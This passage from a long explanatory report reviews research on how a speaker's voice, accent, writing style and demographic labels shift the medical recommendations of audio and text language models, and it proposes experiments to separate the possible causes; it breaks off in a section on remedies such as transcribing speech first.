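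Of these studies of model internals, Li and colleagues' work on pain is the closest to medicine. A probe on the first block of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder detected pain with 74.1% accuracy, averaged over recordings with and without pain, while the model itself scored 49.8%. The researchers also made pairs of recordings with exaggerated differences in pitch. Qwen2.5-Omni picked the higher-pitched recording only 60% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing, although its final layers still contained information about pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correctly every time but still couldn't recognise pain.

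Gemini's accuracy at choosing which of two recordings conveyed more pain rose from 52.4% to 82.2% when the researchers added measurements of the voice, such as pitch and loudness, to the prompt as text. With the measurements but no recording, its accuracy was 89.4%. A medical product that added such measurements to its prompts could make the voice affect its recommendations much more, whether or not the voice was relevant.

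Models also differ in how much they use the voice. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, asked three audio language models to describe the tone of sentences that actors had spoken in seven styles. Probes on the encoders identified the style 82% to 85% of the time, but the models' own answers were right between 19.7% and 53.7% of the time. The researchers then calculated

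reliance on words = N(words) / [N(words) + N(style)]

where N measures how strongly the model's answer is associated with the words or with the style. Qwen2-Audio scored 97.7% and Qwen2.5-Omni 27.2%. The collection has many more sentences than styles, which pushes the scores up, but the gap between the two models remained when the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics. They attribute it to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech as well as text, though the two models differ in other ways too.

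Describing a voice's tone is a different task from using the speaker's age to give advice. Yang and colleagues tested whether models use age with 200 questions that call for different answers to a child and an adult, each spoken by both. Their two published scores imply that Qwen2.5-Omni gave an answer suited to the speaker 50.5% of the time and one suited to the other age group 49.5% of the time, about what a model would score if it ignored the voice. After extra training on examples with the right answer for each speaker, it was right 97.3% of the time. A model that ignores age today could therefore start using it after an update.

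A speaker's background affects some models' answers even without such training. On the 24-speaker accent test in Lin and colleagues' *VIBE*, DeSTA2.5's hobby suggestions had a bias score of 27.4 and Audio Flamingo 3's had a score of 3.0, both statistically significant. Holtermann and colleagues also showed, using lowered voices, that sound alone can change how a model describes a speaker. Neither study examined the models' internal states, so neither can show which information produced the effect.

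### Small effects and borderline decisions

None of the studies of internal states tested treatment recommendations. They cover only a few open models, because outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of Gemini or GPT. Even if those models made little use of the voice on average, it could still change the advice a few patients get.

Suppose a model gives each patient a score, s, and converts it into a probability of recommending surgery:

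probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The model recommends surgery whenever the probability is above 50%, that is, when the score s is above zero. Suppose voice B adds 0.2 to the score the same patient would get with voice A.

| Patient | Score with voice A | Probability with A | Probability with B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly needs surgery | 3.0 | 95.3% | 96.1% | Yes for both |
| Borderline | −0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | No for A, yes for B |
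| Clearly does not | −3.0 | 4.7% | 5.7% | No for both |

The voice changes the decision only for patients whose score with voice A is between −0.2 and 0. If half of 170 patients had scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, about eight or nine would be in that range. The model would recommend surgery for them only with voice B, making the surgery rate five percentage points higher than with voice A. The model's accuracy might hardly change, because in borderline cases the extra recommendations could be right about as often as wrong.

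## How a voice could change a recommendation

A shift of 0.2 in a model's score is enough to change the advice for a borderline patient, and a voice could cause that shift in at least four ways. The model might infer that the patient belongs to a group and apply something it has learned about that group. The voice might move the score without any inference about the person, because the model represents voice and meaning in overlapping directions. The model might miss part of what the patient says. Or it might become more or less likely to answer "yes" whenever the input is speech, regardless of who is speaking.

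Suppose the patient whose abdominal pain gets worse with coughing has no fever and is a borderline case for surgery. When the model is given the text, its score is 0.1, just above zero, so it recommends surgery. When it is given a recording in a low, slow voice with an unfamiliar accent, its score is −0.1, and it advises against surgery. Any of the four causes could produce this result, but the effect of changing something else in the experiment would depend on which cause was responsible.

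### Inferring a group

The model might take the low, slow voice as a sign of age. Suppose it is 80% sure that the patient is old, and has learned from medical texts that surgeons operate less often on old people. If that association lowers the score by 0.25 for a patient who is certainly old, then

change in score = 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2

If this explanation is right, a written note giving the patient's age should have a similar effect to the voice. Two speakers who sound equally old should get the same advice, even if their voices differ in other ways. If the patient says "I'm 35", the voice should stop mattering and the score should return to about 0.1.

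Holtermann and colleagues found that models which detect gender well also stereotype more by voice, which is the best evidence for this route. The evidence for age is weaker because the models in the surgery experiment were poor at recognising age.

A model may also infer a different group from the one the voice suggests. In Liu and colleagues' test, all five models became more likely to call the same voice female as the topic became more stereotypically feminine. Each step, from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds of a female label by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. If a man with abdominal pain mentions that he works in a nursery, a model might treat him as a woman despite his low voice. An experiment comparing male and female voices reading his words could then find no gap, even though the model had applied a gender stereotype to both.

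The association must also be strong enough to change a decision. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The written applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. If a name barely affects triage, a voice that only suggests the same group may not affect it much either. But a voice can be a stronger cue than a name, and the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so they may have shown less bias than usual.

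### Overlapping directions for voice and meaning

A voice could also change the score without telling the model anything about the patient. Suppose the model reads the severity of the symptoms along one direction in its internal state. If the low, slow voice moves the state by one unit, at an angle of about 102 degrees to the severity direction, then

change in score = 1 × cos(102°) ≈ −0.2

The effect is the same as if the patient had described slightly milder symptoms. At exactly 90 degrees, the voice would have no effect.

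This explanation predicts a gap even in models that have no concept of the group. Stating the patient's age would not remove the gap, and gradual changes in the voice should produce gradual changes in the score. The direction of the gap could differ between models because it depends on how each model's internal states happen to be arranged.

The leakage theorem of Shamsaie and Modarressi describes how large such gaps should be on average in an audio encoder. It uses the following terms:

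- The meaning subspace is the set of directions that best distinguish the sentences in their TRIAD corpus, whoever says them. The voice subspace is the set that best distinguishes the voices, whatever they say. Each has m dimensions, and the researchers use m = 8.
- Leakage, written Λ (lambda), is the overlap between the two subspaces. To calculate it, the researchers pair a direction in one subspace with the closest direction in the other, then repeat this with directions at right angles to those already used. Λ is the average squared cosine of the eight angles. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.
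- δ (delta) is the distance between the average internal states for two groups of speakers.
- A linear readout is a list of weights that turns an internal state into a score. Its total length is 1, and ρ (rho) is the length of the part that lies in the meaning subspace. A readout with ρ = 1 uses only the meaning directions.
- Disparity, D, is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The mean-square disparity is the average of D² over many random readouts and many random directions of difference between the groups.

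The theorem states that

mean-square disparity ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

With ρ = 1, δ = 2, Λ = 0.2 and m = 8, this gives

1² × 2² × 0.2 / 8 = 0.1

A typical gap between the groups' scores would be about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1), even though the readout uses only the directions for meaning.

The proof is mostly geometry. The squared distance between the groups is δ² = 4, and on average Λδ² = 0.8 of it falls inside the meaning subspace. A random readout in eight dimensions captures an eighth of that, or 0.1. If ρ is below 1, the readout also uses directions outside the meaning subspace. These can add to the disparity but can't reduce the average, so the theorem gives a minimum.

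Some readouts do much worse than average. Shamsaie and Modarressi also consider the closest pair of directions, whose cosine they call the peak leakage, ℓ. If the groups differ along the voice direction in that pair, any readout whose cosine with the meaning direction is at least ρ has

D ≥ δ × [ρℓ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(1 − ℓ²)]

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For Whisper's encoder, ℓ is 0.74. With δ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.75.

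The researchers scored ten encoders from 0 to 1 on how well they distinguish different sentences. The accent gap in the table is the difference between an encoder's scores for the best and worst accents.

| Encoder | Type | Leakage (Λ) | Accent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | Transcription or meaning | 0.56 | 0.091 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Transcription or meaning | 0.51 | 0.089 |
| Voxtral-Mini | Transcription or meaning | 0.49 | 0.071 |
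| Qwen2-Audio | Transcription or meaning | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| WavTokenizer | Audio compression | 0.47 | 0.078 |
| Mimi | Audio compression | 0.44 | 0.061 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Learns without transcripts | 0.33 | 0.046 |
| emotion2vec | Learns without transcripts | 0.31 | 0.055 |
| HuBERT | Learns without transcripts | 0.30 | 0.051 |
| WavLM | Learns without transcripts | 0.29 | 0.041 |

Two random eight-dimensional subspaces in a 1,000-dimensional space would have a leakage of about 0.008, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. DeSTA2.5, one of the models in the surgery experiment, uses Whisper large-v3 as its encoder.

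Leakage and measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten encoders (reported 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.98). A standard formula for ten data points gives a wider interval, 0.72 to 0.98. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. When ρ = 1, the two sides of the theorem are equal, so disparity has to rise with leakage unless δ varies a lot between encoders. Shamsaie and Modarressi reply that they calculated leakage from the angles alone and measured disparity separately, with 4,000 readouts and group differences. The result is good evidence that real encoders have this overlap, although a high correlation was fairly likely in advance.

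The theorem is about linear readouts of audio encoders, not medical decisions. An audio language model passes the encoder's output through dozens more layers, which could shrink or increase the overlap. Its readout also isn't random, and training might lead it to use directions that encode meaning and that the voice doesn't affect. The typical gap of 0.32 therefore can't be added to a surgery score.

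Other evidence points against a large overlap between speaker and speech-sound information. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) reports that, in two encoders that learn from audio alone, the directions that distinguished speakers were almost at right angles to those that distinguished speech sounds. When the researchers removed the speaker directions, a probe could no longer identify the speaker, but speech sounds remained easy to tell apart. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests that such separation may be a general principle in these encoders.

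The two sets of results may be compatible. Speech sounds are not the same as the meaning of a sentence, and the encoders that learned without transcripts also had the lowest leakage in TRIAD. Many audio language models use encoders trained to transcribe, which had higher leakage. One such model, Qwen2-Audio, also showed signs of overlap in Billa's erasure experiment.

### Missing part of the description

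An unfamiliar voice might be harder for the model to understand. If the model misses the detail about coughing, which would have added 0.2 to the patient's score, the score falls from 0.1 to −0.1. If it misses the word "no" in "no fever", the score might rise. These errors would therefore raise some patients' scores and lower others', unless the model consistently defaults to one recommendation when information is missing, such as advising against surgery.

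If a recommendation changes because the model missed a detail spoken in an unfamiliar voice, the model should also fail a direct question about that detail. Supplying a correct transcript with the recording should remove the difference in recommendations between voices, and adding background noise to a familiar voice should change recommendations in a similar way.

Noise harms comprehension in audio language models. When Billa mixed other people's chatter into recordings at the same volume as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the accuracy of a cascade using Whisper fell by only 2.6 percentage points. A model that does well on clear recordings may therefore do much worse when the speech is harder to understand. Shamsaie and Modarressi found gaps between accents on comprehension questions, which is consistent with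 this.

Missing words are a less convincing explanation for the accent gaps in helpfulness. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues examined 879 answers their judge model had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and only 5% contained obvious failures such as garbled text or a repetition of the question. OmniVinci gave 568 of the 879, although it transcribed every accent well. A model might still transcribe every word correctly but represent the meaning less well when asked for advice, and a transcription test would not detect that.

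The models in that study could barely name the accents, so overlapping directions or weaker comprehension explains the gaps more naturally than an inference about the speaker's origin. Such an inference is still possible, because the models may answer "US English" by default even if they can tell accents apart. A probe trained on their internal states would test this better than asking them to name the accent.

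### Becoming more or less ready to say yes

Finally, spoken input might lower the score by 0.2 for every patient and every voice, which would be a pure modality shift. The patient with abdominal pain would then lose the recommendation for surgery even if a young person with a familiar accent read the same words.

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a question regardless of its content acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested text models with more than 37,000 variations of questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the earlier study found models leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A model can therefore already favour one answer, and speech might change the strength of that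 preference.

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a medical task in which speech seems to have this kind of effect. They gave eight open audio language models older adults' descriptions of a kitchen scene and asked whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two options, so that a fixed preference for option A or B would cancel out.

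In one set of 99 recordings, 20 speakers had dementia and the rest were healthy. Voxtral classed 46.5% of the speakers as impaired when it received only the transcript, and 82.8% when it also received the recording. For Gemma-4-12B, adding the recording lowered the figure from 61.6% to 38.4%. Accuracy, averaged over healthy and impaired speakers, fell from 74.1% to 57.6% for Voxtral and from 70.9% to 51.0% for Gemma, even though the recordings contained real clues, such as pauses, that could have improved the results.

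Zhao and colleagues also showed that a model's preference for one answer can change almost independently of its ability to tell patients apart. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons in the language model's layers that were most active for healthy speakers. In Kimi-Audio, this changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers the model had previously judged correctly, compared with 16% when they switched off random neurons. In the four strongest cases, across three models, adding a single constant to every score explained 61% to 91% of the change. The speakers' order from least to most impaired stayed largely the same.

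Switching off these neurons didn't change the models' judgements of the speaker's gender, so the neurons seem to affect this decision rather than a general tendency to choose one option. The experiment shows that a small part of a model can move the threshold for a medical judgement for nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that speech shifts the answers through the same neurons.

The large shifts between text and audio in the surgery experiment fit this pattern, since their direction also varied by model. Speech also made the models that Wei and colleagues tested more sensitive to the order of the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity score rose from 0.085 with text to 0.173 with audio.

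A general shift can't create a gap between voices, but it can make one look larger or smaller. Suppose an old-sounding voice multiplies the odds that the model recommends surgery by 0.7. If the model recommends surgery for 50% of young voices, it will recommend it for about 41% of old ones, a gap of nine percentage points. If speech makes the model recommend surgery much less often overall, so that the rate for young voices is only 5%, the rate for old ones will be about 3.6%, a gap of 1.4 points.

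This changes how some of Tam and Chen's results compare. The odds of a recommendation for old voices were about 0.48 times those for young voices both when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered directly and when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a diagnosis first, even though the gaps were 11.8 and 7.6 points. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for only 3.6% of each group with direct answers, which left little room for a gap to appear.

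### An experiment to separate the causes

A clinical test could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Clinicians would choose a few hundred cases, including many borderline ones, and leave out the patient's age. At least a dozen young and a dozen old speakers would then read every case aloud. For each recording, the experimenter would note the model's probability of a "yes" where it is available, because this probability can change even when the decision doesn't. The table shows what each explanation predicts if old voices initially get fewer recommendations for surgery, or if all voices get fewer than the text does.

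| Change to the test | Inferred group | Overlapping directions | Missed words | General readiness to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the patient's age | Gap between voices disappears | Gap stays | Gap stays | Shift from text stays |
| Add a correct transcript to the recording | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears | Shift stays |
| Replace the recording with the model's own transcript | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap stays | Shift disappears |
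| Ask whether the patient can safely avoid surgery | More "yes" answers for old voices | More "yes" answers for old voices | Depends on the missing words | Fewer "yes" answers for all voices |

The last change separates a general tendency not to answer "yes" from a tendency to advise against surgery. A model with the second tendency should answer "yes" more often when the question is about avoiding an operation.

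A written label would provide a further test of whether the model infers a group. Peng and Nuchged compared a model's answers to a transcript, a transcript with a written description of the tone, and the recording itself. The same idea can be applied to age:

relative effect of voice = (old voice − young voice) / (text labelled old − text labelled young)

If old voices get six percentage points fewer recommendations than young ones, and the label "old" has an effect of eight points, the voice effect is 0.75 times the label effect. That would fit a model that infers age from the voice with some uncertainty. If the voice has an effect but the label has none, inferred age probably doesn't explain the voice effect. Tam and Chen's text-plus-profile condition could have provided this comparison, but its published rates are identical to those for text alone.

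The experimenter could also add a medically irrelevant detail, such as a job in a nursery or a garage, to test whether the advice depends on the gender the model infers or on the sound of the voice itself. The model should receive one case at a time, because Vohra and Ravikiran's models treated applications with identical content as equal when they appeared side by side, and the order of the candidates mattered as much as any demographic difference. Asking the question in several ways would help show whether a result depends on the wording.

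A gap in recommendations may have more than one cause. Suppose a model makes a recommendation ten percentage points less often for old voices than for young ones. Adding a correct transcript reduces the gap to seven points, and also stating the patient's age reduces it to two. Missed words would seem to account for three points and an inference about age for five, leaving two that could come from overlapping directions. But models tend to give text more weight than sound, so adding a transcript might weaken every effect of the voice, including those unrelated to mishearing. To check this, the experimenter could ask the model factual questions about each recording and recalculate the original gap using only cases where it answered every question correctly for both voices.

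## How spoken input differs from written input

Language models that receive only text also change their medical advice when the clinical facts stay the same. Some of that sensitivity will carry over to speech, because a spoken description still consists of words. Many models are also less accurate with spoken questions than written ones, whoever is speaking. A fair test of voice bias has to account for both effects.

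### Labels on a written case

Omar and colleagues published the best-known study of demographic labels in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions: one with no personal background and 31 that described the patient's social or demographic identity. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports more than 1.7 million answers in total, or about six from each model for each version of a case. Some accounts give 432,000, probably from an earlier version of the study.

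The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labeled high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for patients labeled low-income. They more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. A label can sometimes justify different care, since a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover, but a high income doesn't make a scan more necessary.

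The direction of these biases varies between studies. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases with 33 descriptions of the patient. In ambiguous cases, the models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no description, and recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. Both results are in the opposite direction from those of the earlier study. The differences shrank when a case contained clearer diagnostic information, so the descriptions seem to matter most in borderline decisions.

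### Tone, capitals and extra spaces

A patient's writing style can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered written cases in nine ways meant to preserve the clinical facts. They used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a test or other resource. They also ran the original cases several times to measure how much the answers varied without any edits, and compared the effects of the edits with that variation.

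The table gives some of the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the noise floor. The last column covers patients whom the models wrongly switched to managing at home.

| Change to the text | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, "colourful" language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
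| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

A small language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so it may have altered a clinical detail in some of them. Simple text rules added the capitals and extra spaces, so such changes can't explain their effect.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the words that revealed gender and asked each model to infer it. Changes in wording affected the advice differently for patients the model classified as women than for those it classified as men. This suggests that inferred gender can affect a model's advice even when nobody states it. However, the two groups also had different illnesses, which could explain part of the difference.

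*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared models with ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o gave the correct advice 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

A rewrite might change what a good doctor would recommend, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, and 1.3 for MedGemma, a medical model. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but a small change was very likely because the cases were chosen for stable physician advice.

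Rewording changed the advice in different directions in the two studies. In the first, it led the models to recommend too little care. In the second, the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that the advice is unreliable than that models undertreat patients who write in a certain way.

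### The same illness in a patient's words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested larger changes in wording. "Voice" in their title means a style of writing, and no model received audio. They had a Gemini model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three styles: a clinician's summary, an account by a patient worried about money and work, and one by a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. A second automated step checked that each retelling kept every original fact.

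Across 12 open models, average accuracy was 0.635 for the clinical style, 0.546 for the money-and-work style and 0.531 for the cultural style. Every model was less accurate with both patient styles than with the clinical style, and accuracy fell at least as much in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

One case describes a man with frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version states that he denies hallucinations. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis from the clinical version. From the cultural version, only two did, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, although the patient had denied having any.

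The patient versions differed from the clinical ones in more than style. They were more than twice as long, only about half gave the age as a number, and most added a relevant detail such as a home remedy. The Gemini model also wrote them at a more random setting. Singh and colleagues found that length and added details had little effect on the accuracy gap, and that a missing age explained a small part of it. In 84 cases, the money-and-work version happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical version. Missing facts therefore can't fully explain the gap, but the researchers can't separate style from the other differences.

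Telling the models to ignore the patient's style narrowed the gap by only 14%, mostly by making the answers to the clinical versions worse. A two-step rewriting method worked better:

1. The model rewrites the patient's account as a short clinical summary. It keeps the symptoms, numbers and medical history, and drops emotions, money worries and metaphors.
2. The same model answers the question from the summary, without access to the original account.

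For the 11 models that could follow these steps, the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient styles fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. Accuracy on the patient styles rose from 54.7% to 58.6%, while accuracy on the clinical style fell slightly, from 64.5% to 63.3%. Having the model fill in a fixed form instead of writing prose narrowed the gap about as much, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with the prose summary, probably because the form left out more clinical information.

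Rewriting also introduced errors. In 34% of the summaries of patient-style accounts, the model stated a numerical age that the patient had not given, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. An audio language model that summarised a recording might make the same mistake by guessing the patient's age from their voice, and the guess would then look like a fact in the medical record.

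### Typed and spoken cases compared

| | Typed case | Spoken case |
|---|---|---|
| Is a trait stated or implied? | A label states it, and writing style may imply it | The voice implies age, sex and origin unless the patient states them |
| Can someone delete it? | Yes, if it is a label | Not without altering the rest of the recording |
| Does it vary by degree? | A label is present or absent | A voice can sound slightly or very old |
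| Can the patient hide it? | Often, by leaving it out | Rarely, because every word carries the voice |
| Can recognition errors occur? | No, the model receives what the patient typed | Yes, and more often for some speakers |

The differences in the first two rows affect how experimenters can measure bias. Omar and colleagues could compare each labeled case with an unlabeled version, but a recording always has a voice. Experimenters can compare an old voice with a young one, but they have no voice without an apparent age to use as a control. They can't use the written case as the control either, because switching to speech may change the advice for every speaker.

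A trait is easier to remove from text than from speech, but removing it still has side effects. In *The Medium is the Message*, removing gender from the text changed the advice almost as often as swapping it did. Similarly, Holtermann and colleagues found that shifting a voice's pitch with software affected some models' answers even when the shift was inaudible.

With spoken input, two people of the same age could get different advice because their voices sound different ages. A written age of "70" is the same for every 70-year-old, but some 70-year-olds sound 60 and others sound 80. A bias against old-sounding voices would mainly affect those who sound 80, and an analysis that grouped patients by their real age could underestimate it.

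A patient filling in a form can leave out their income or use software to correct their grammar, but to hide their accent on the phone, they would have to keep up a different one for the whole conversation, possibly while in pain.

Speech recognition errors add a disadvantage that typed cases don't have. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found higher error rates for every non-native group it tested than for US English speakers reading aloud. Such errors can make medical answers less accurate. In *MedSpeak* (2026), a language model without extra training answered 58.9% of medical exam questions correctly from the original text and 54.9% from a recogniser's transcripts of the spoken questions.

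### What a transcript still carries

A transcript can carry a speaker's dialect, hesitations and choice of words, so it is not a neutral baseline. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) states that a cascade, which transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, "cannot act on the voice by construction". This is true of pitch and loudness, but not always of the other features.

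Spoken input can differ from written input in grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue a text in Standard American English even when it had begun in African American English. The effect was strongest for negative concord, in which two negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The test was not medical, but patients use the same grammar to describe symptoms. The money-and-work version of the dementia case includes the phrase "I don't have no fever", which a model could misread as a report of fever.

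Writing style can also suggest who the patient is. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models inferred users' ethnicity from their writing and applied different standards when deciding whether to recommend medical help. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), one commercial model gave different triage advice depending on the language of the prompt. The paper attributes this to the model inferring where the patient lived and therefore what care was available. An accent could prompt a similar inference. Stating the patient's location would help test for this effect.

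Hesitations matter if the speech recogniser transcribes them. A transcript full of "um" and "I think maybe" resembles the uncertain language that changed some of the advice on home care in Gourabathina and colleagues' first study.

Age seems much harder to infer from a transcript. *SPARC* (2026) tested whether systems could tell from transcripts alone if two speakers were in the same age group. When the topics differed, GPT-5-mini had an AUC of only 0.557, where 0.5 is chance. A cascade should therefore remove most of the influence of how old a patient sounds, unless the speech recogniser makes more mistakes with older voices.

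Experiments with cloned voices rule out dialect grammar and word choice as causes, but they also leave out part of the disadvantage a real patient might face. A patient with an unfamiliar accent may also use unfamiliar grammar, and a model could respond to both.

### Losing accuracy when a question is spoken

Even with the same words and a clear voice, many models answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, measure this by comparing an original text model given written questions with its speech-adapted version given spoken ones. They identify two causes:

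forgetting = D(original model with text, adapted model with text)

misalignment = D(adapted model with text, adapted model with speech)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are. It is zero when they match. Suppose the adapted model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% after the written case, and the reverse after the spoken one. The misalignment for that answer is

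0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.08

Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of a small model with different data and methods. Misalignment alone explained about 75% of the variation in how well these versions answered spoken questions, and adding forgetting to the analysis explained hardly any more.

They also compared existing models on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Their results allow each model's total loss of accuracy to be split into two parts: the accuracy it lost on text when developers adapted it to speech, and the further drop when the adapted model receives speech instead of text. All figures are in percentage points.

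| Model | Total loss | Lost on text | Further loss with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| DiVA | 26.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 |

For comparison, cascades built from Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost 2.2 to 2.5 points in total. An experiment that gives the same audio language model both text and speech measures only the difference in the last column. That difference is 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but the model's rate of surgery recommendations rose by 9.4 points in Tam and Chen's experiment.

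How much accuracy a model loses with speech also depends on the task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), most of the gap between speech and text came from puzzles about which of several people were telling the truth. Without those puzzles, one model did 1.9 points better with speech than with text. Keeping track of which medicine a patient says caused which side effect may be a similar problem. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests, Qwen3-Omni lost little accuracy on reading comprehension about Wikipedia articles but much more on tasks such as picking out names, where the exact words matter. Drug names might cause similar trouble. *S³-Bench* (2026) found that nearly all the speech models it tested did worse on scientific questions than the text models inside them, usually by more than 5%.

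The best recent models have closed much of the gap on some tests. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* originally reported that GPT-4o scored 92% on the text version of the questions but did much worse on the spoken version. The company's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now lists several speech models above 99% on the spoken version. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, six Gemini models did about equally well with text and audio, while nine open configurations did better with text.

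Clean test recordings may hide some of the remaining loss. Siegel, of the data company Scale AI, reports that hesitations and other irregularities in real speech lowered some models' performance by up to 21.5% compared with synthetic speech, though the top Gemini models handled real speech well. In Michael and colleagues' study of real clinical calls, a small open model was 12.7 points less accurate at detecting frustration from recordings than from transcripts, even though the recordings contained more information. Two leading models did slightly better with the recordings, but the differences could be due to chance.

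### Subtracting the general loss

Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80% of written cases. With recordings of the same cases, it is right 76%, 75% and 74% of the time for three speakers, and 67% for a fourth speaker with a different accent. Accuracy drops by an average of five points for the first three speakers, so only eight of the 13 points lost with the fourth are specific to that speaker. An experimenter who tested only the fourth speaker might blame the accent for all 13.

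Those eight points could still come from misheard words. Ambilduke and colleagues address this by testing how well models transcribe speech and answer factual questions for each group before testing for stereotyping. Most models did about equally well across groups, but DeSTA2.5 lost the most accuracy on accented speech. If its advice also differed by accent, poor comprehension would be the first explanation to check.

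The same subtraction works for how often a model recommends surgery, which can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Every speaker has to read the same cases, because speech lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. If the fourth speaker had read the cases with the longest lists of medicines, the extra eight points might be due to those lists rather than the accent.

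## Ways to reduce and test for voice bias

By late 2026, automated voice systems were handling large numbers of patients' calls. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls that went directly to a triage nurse by nearly two thirds. Pennic (2026), in *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents*, reports that Vocca's phone agents handle more than a million calls a month for 15,000 medical practitioners.

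The right remedy depends partly on whether a system is a cascade or an audio language model. *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, from the American company Hippocratic AI, classes the company's patient-calling system, Polaris, as a cascade, so the bias results for audio language models don't apply directly to Polaris 5.0. The paper describes models that take in and produce speech directly as faster but typically worse on clinical accuracy and safety, though the company has an interest in making that claim.

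An AWS product listing describes Hippocratic AI's agents as "non-diagnostic" and lists uses such as follow-up calls and chronic disease management. But an agent that decides whether to continue a call or transfer it to a nurse is making a triage decision. Hippocratic AI reports 99.75% accuracy in identifying calls that need a clinician, based on 3,400 transcripts labelled by nurses. Because the nurses worked from transcripts, their labels don't account for anything evident only in the recording, such as wheezing.

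### Transcribing first

A cascade keeps the sound of the voice from the language model, although dialect words, hesitations and the recogniser's mistakes still get through.

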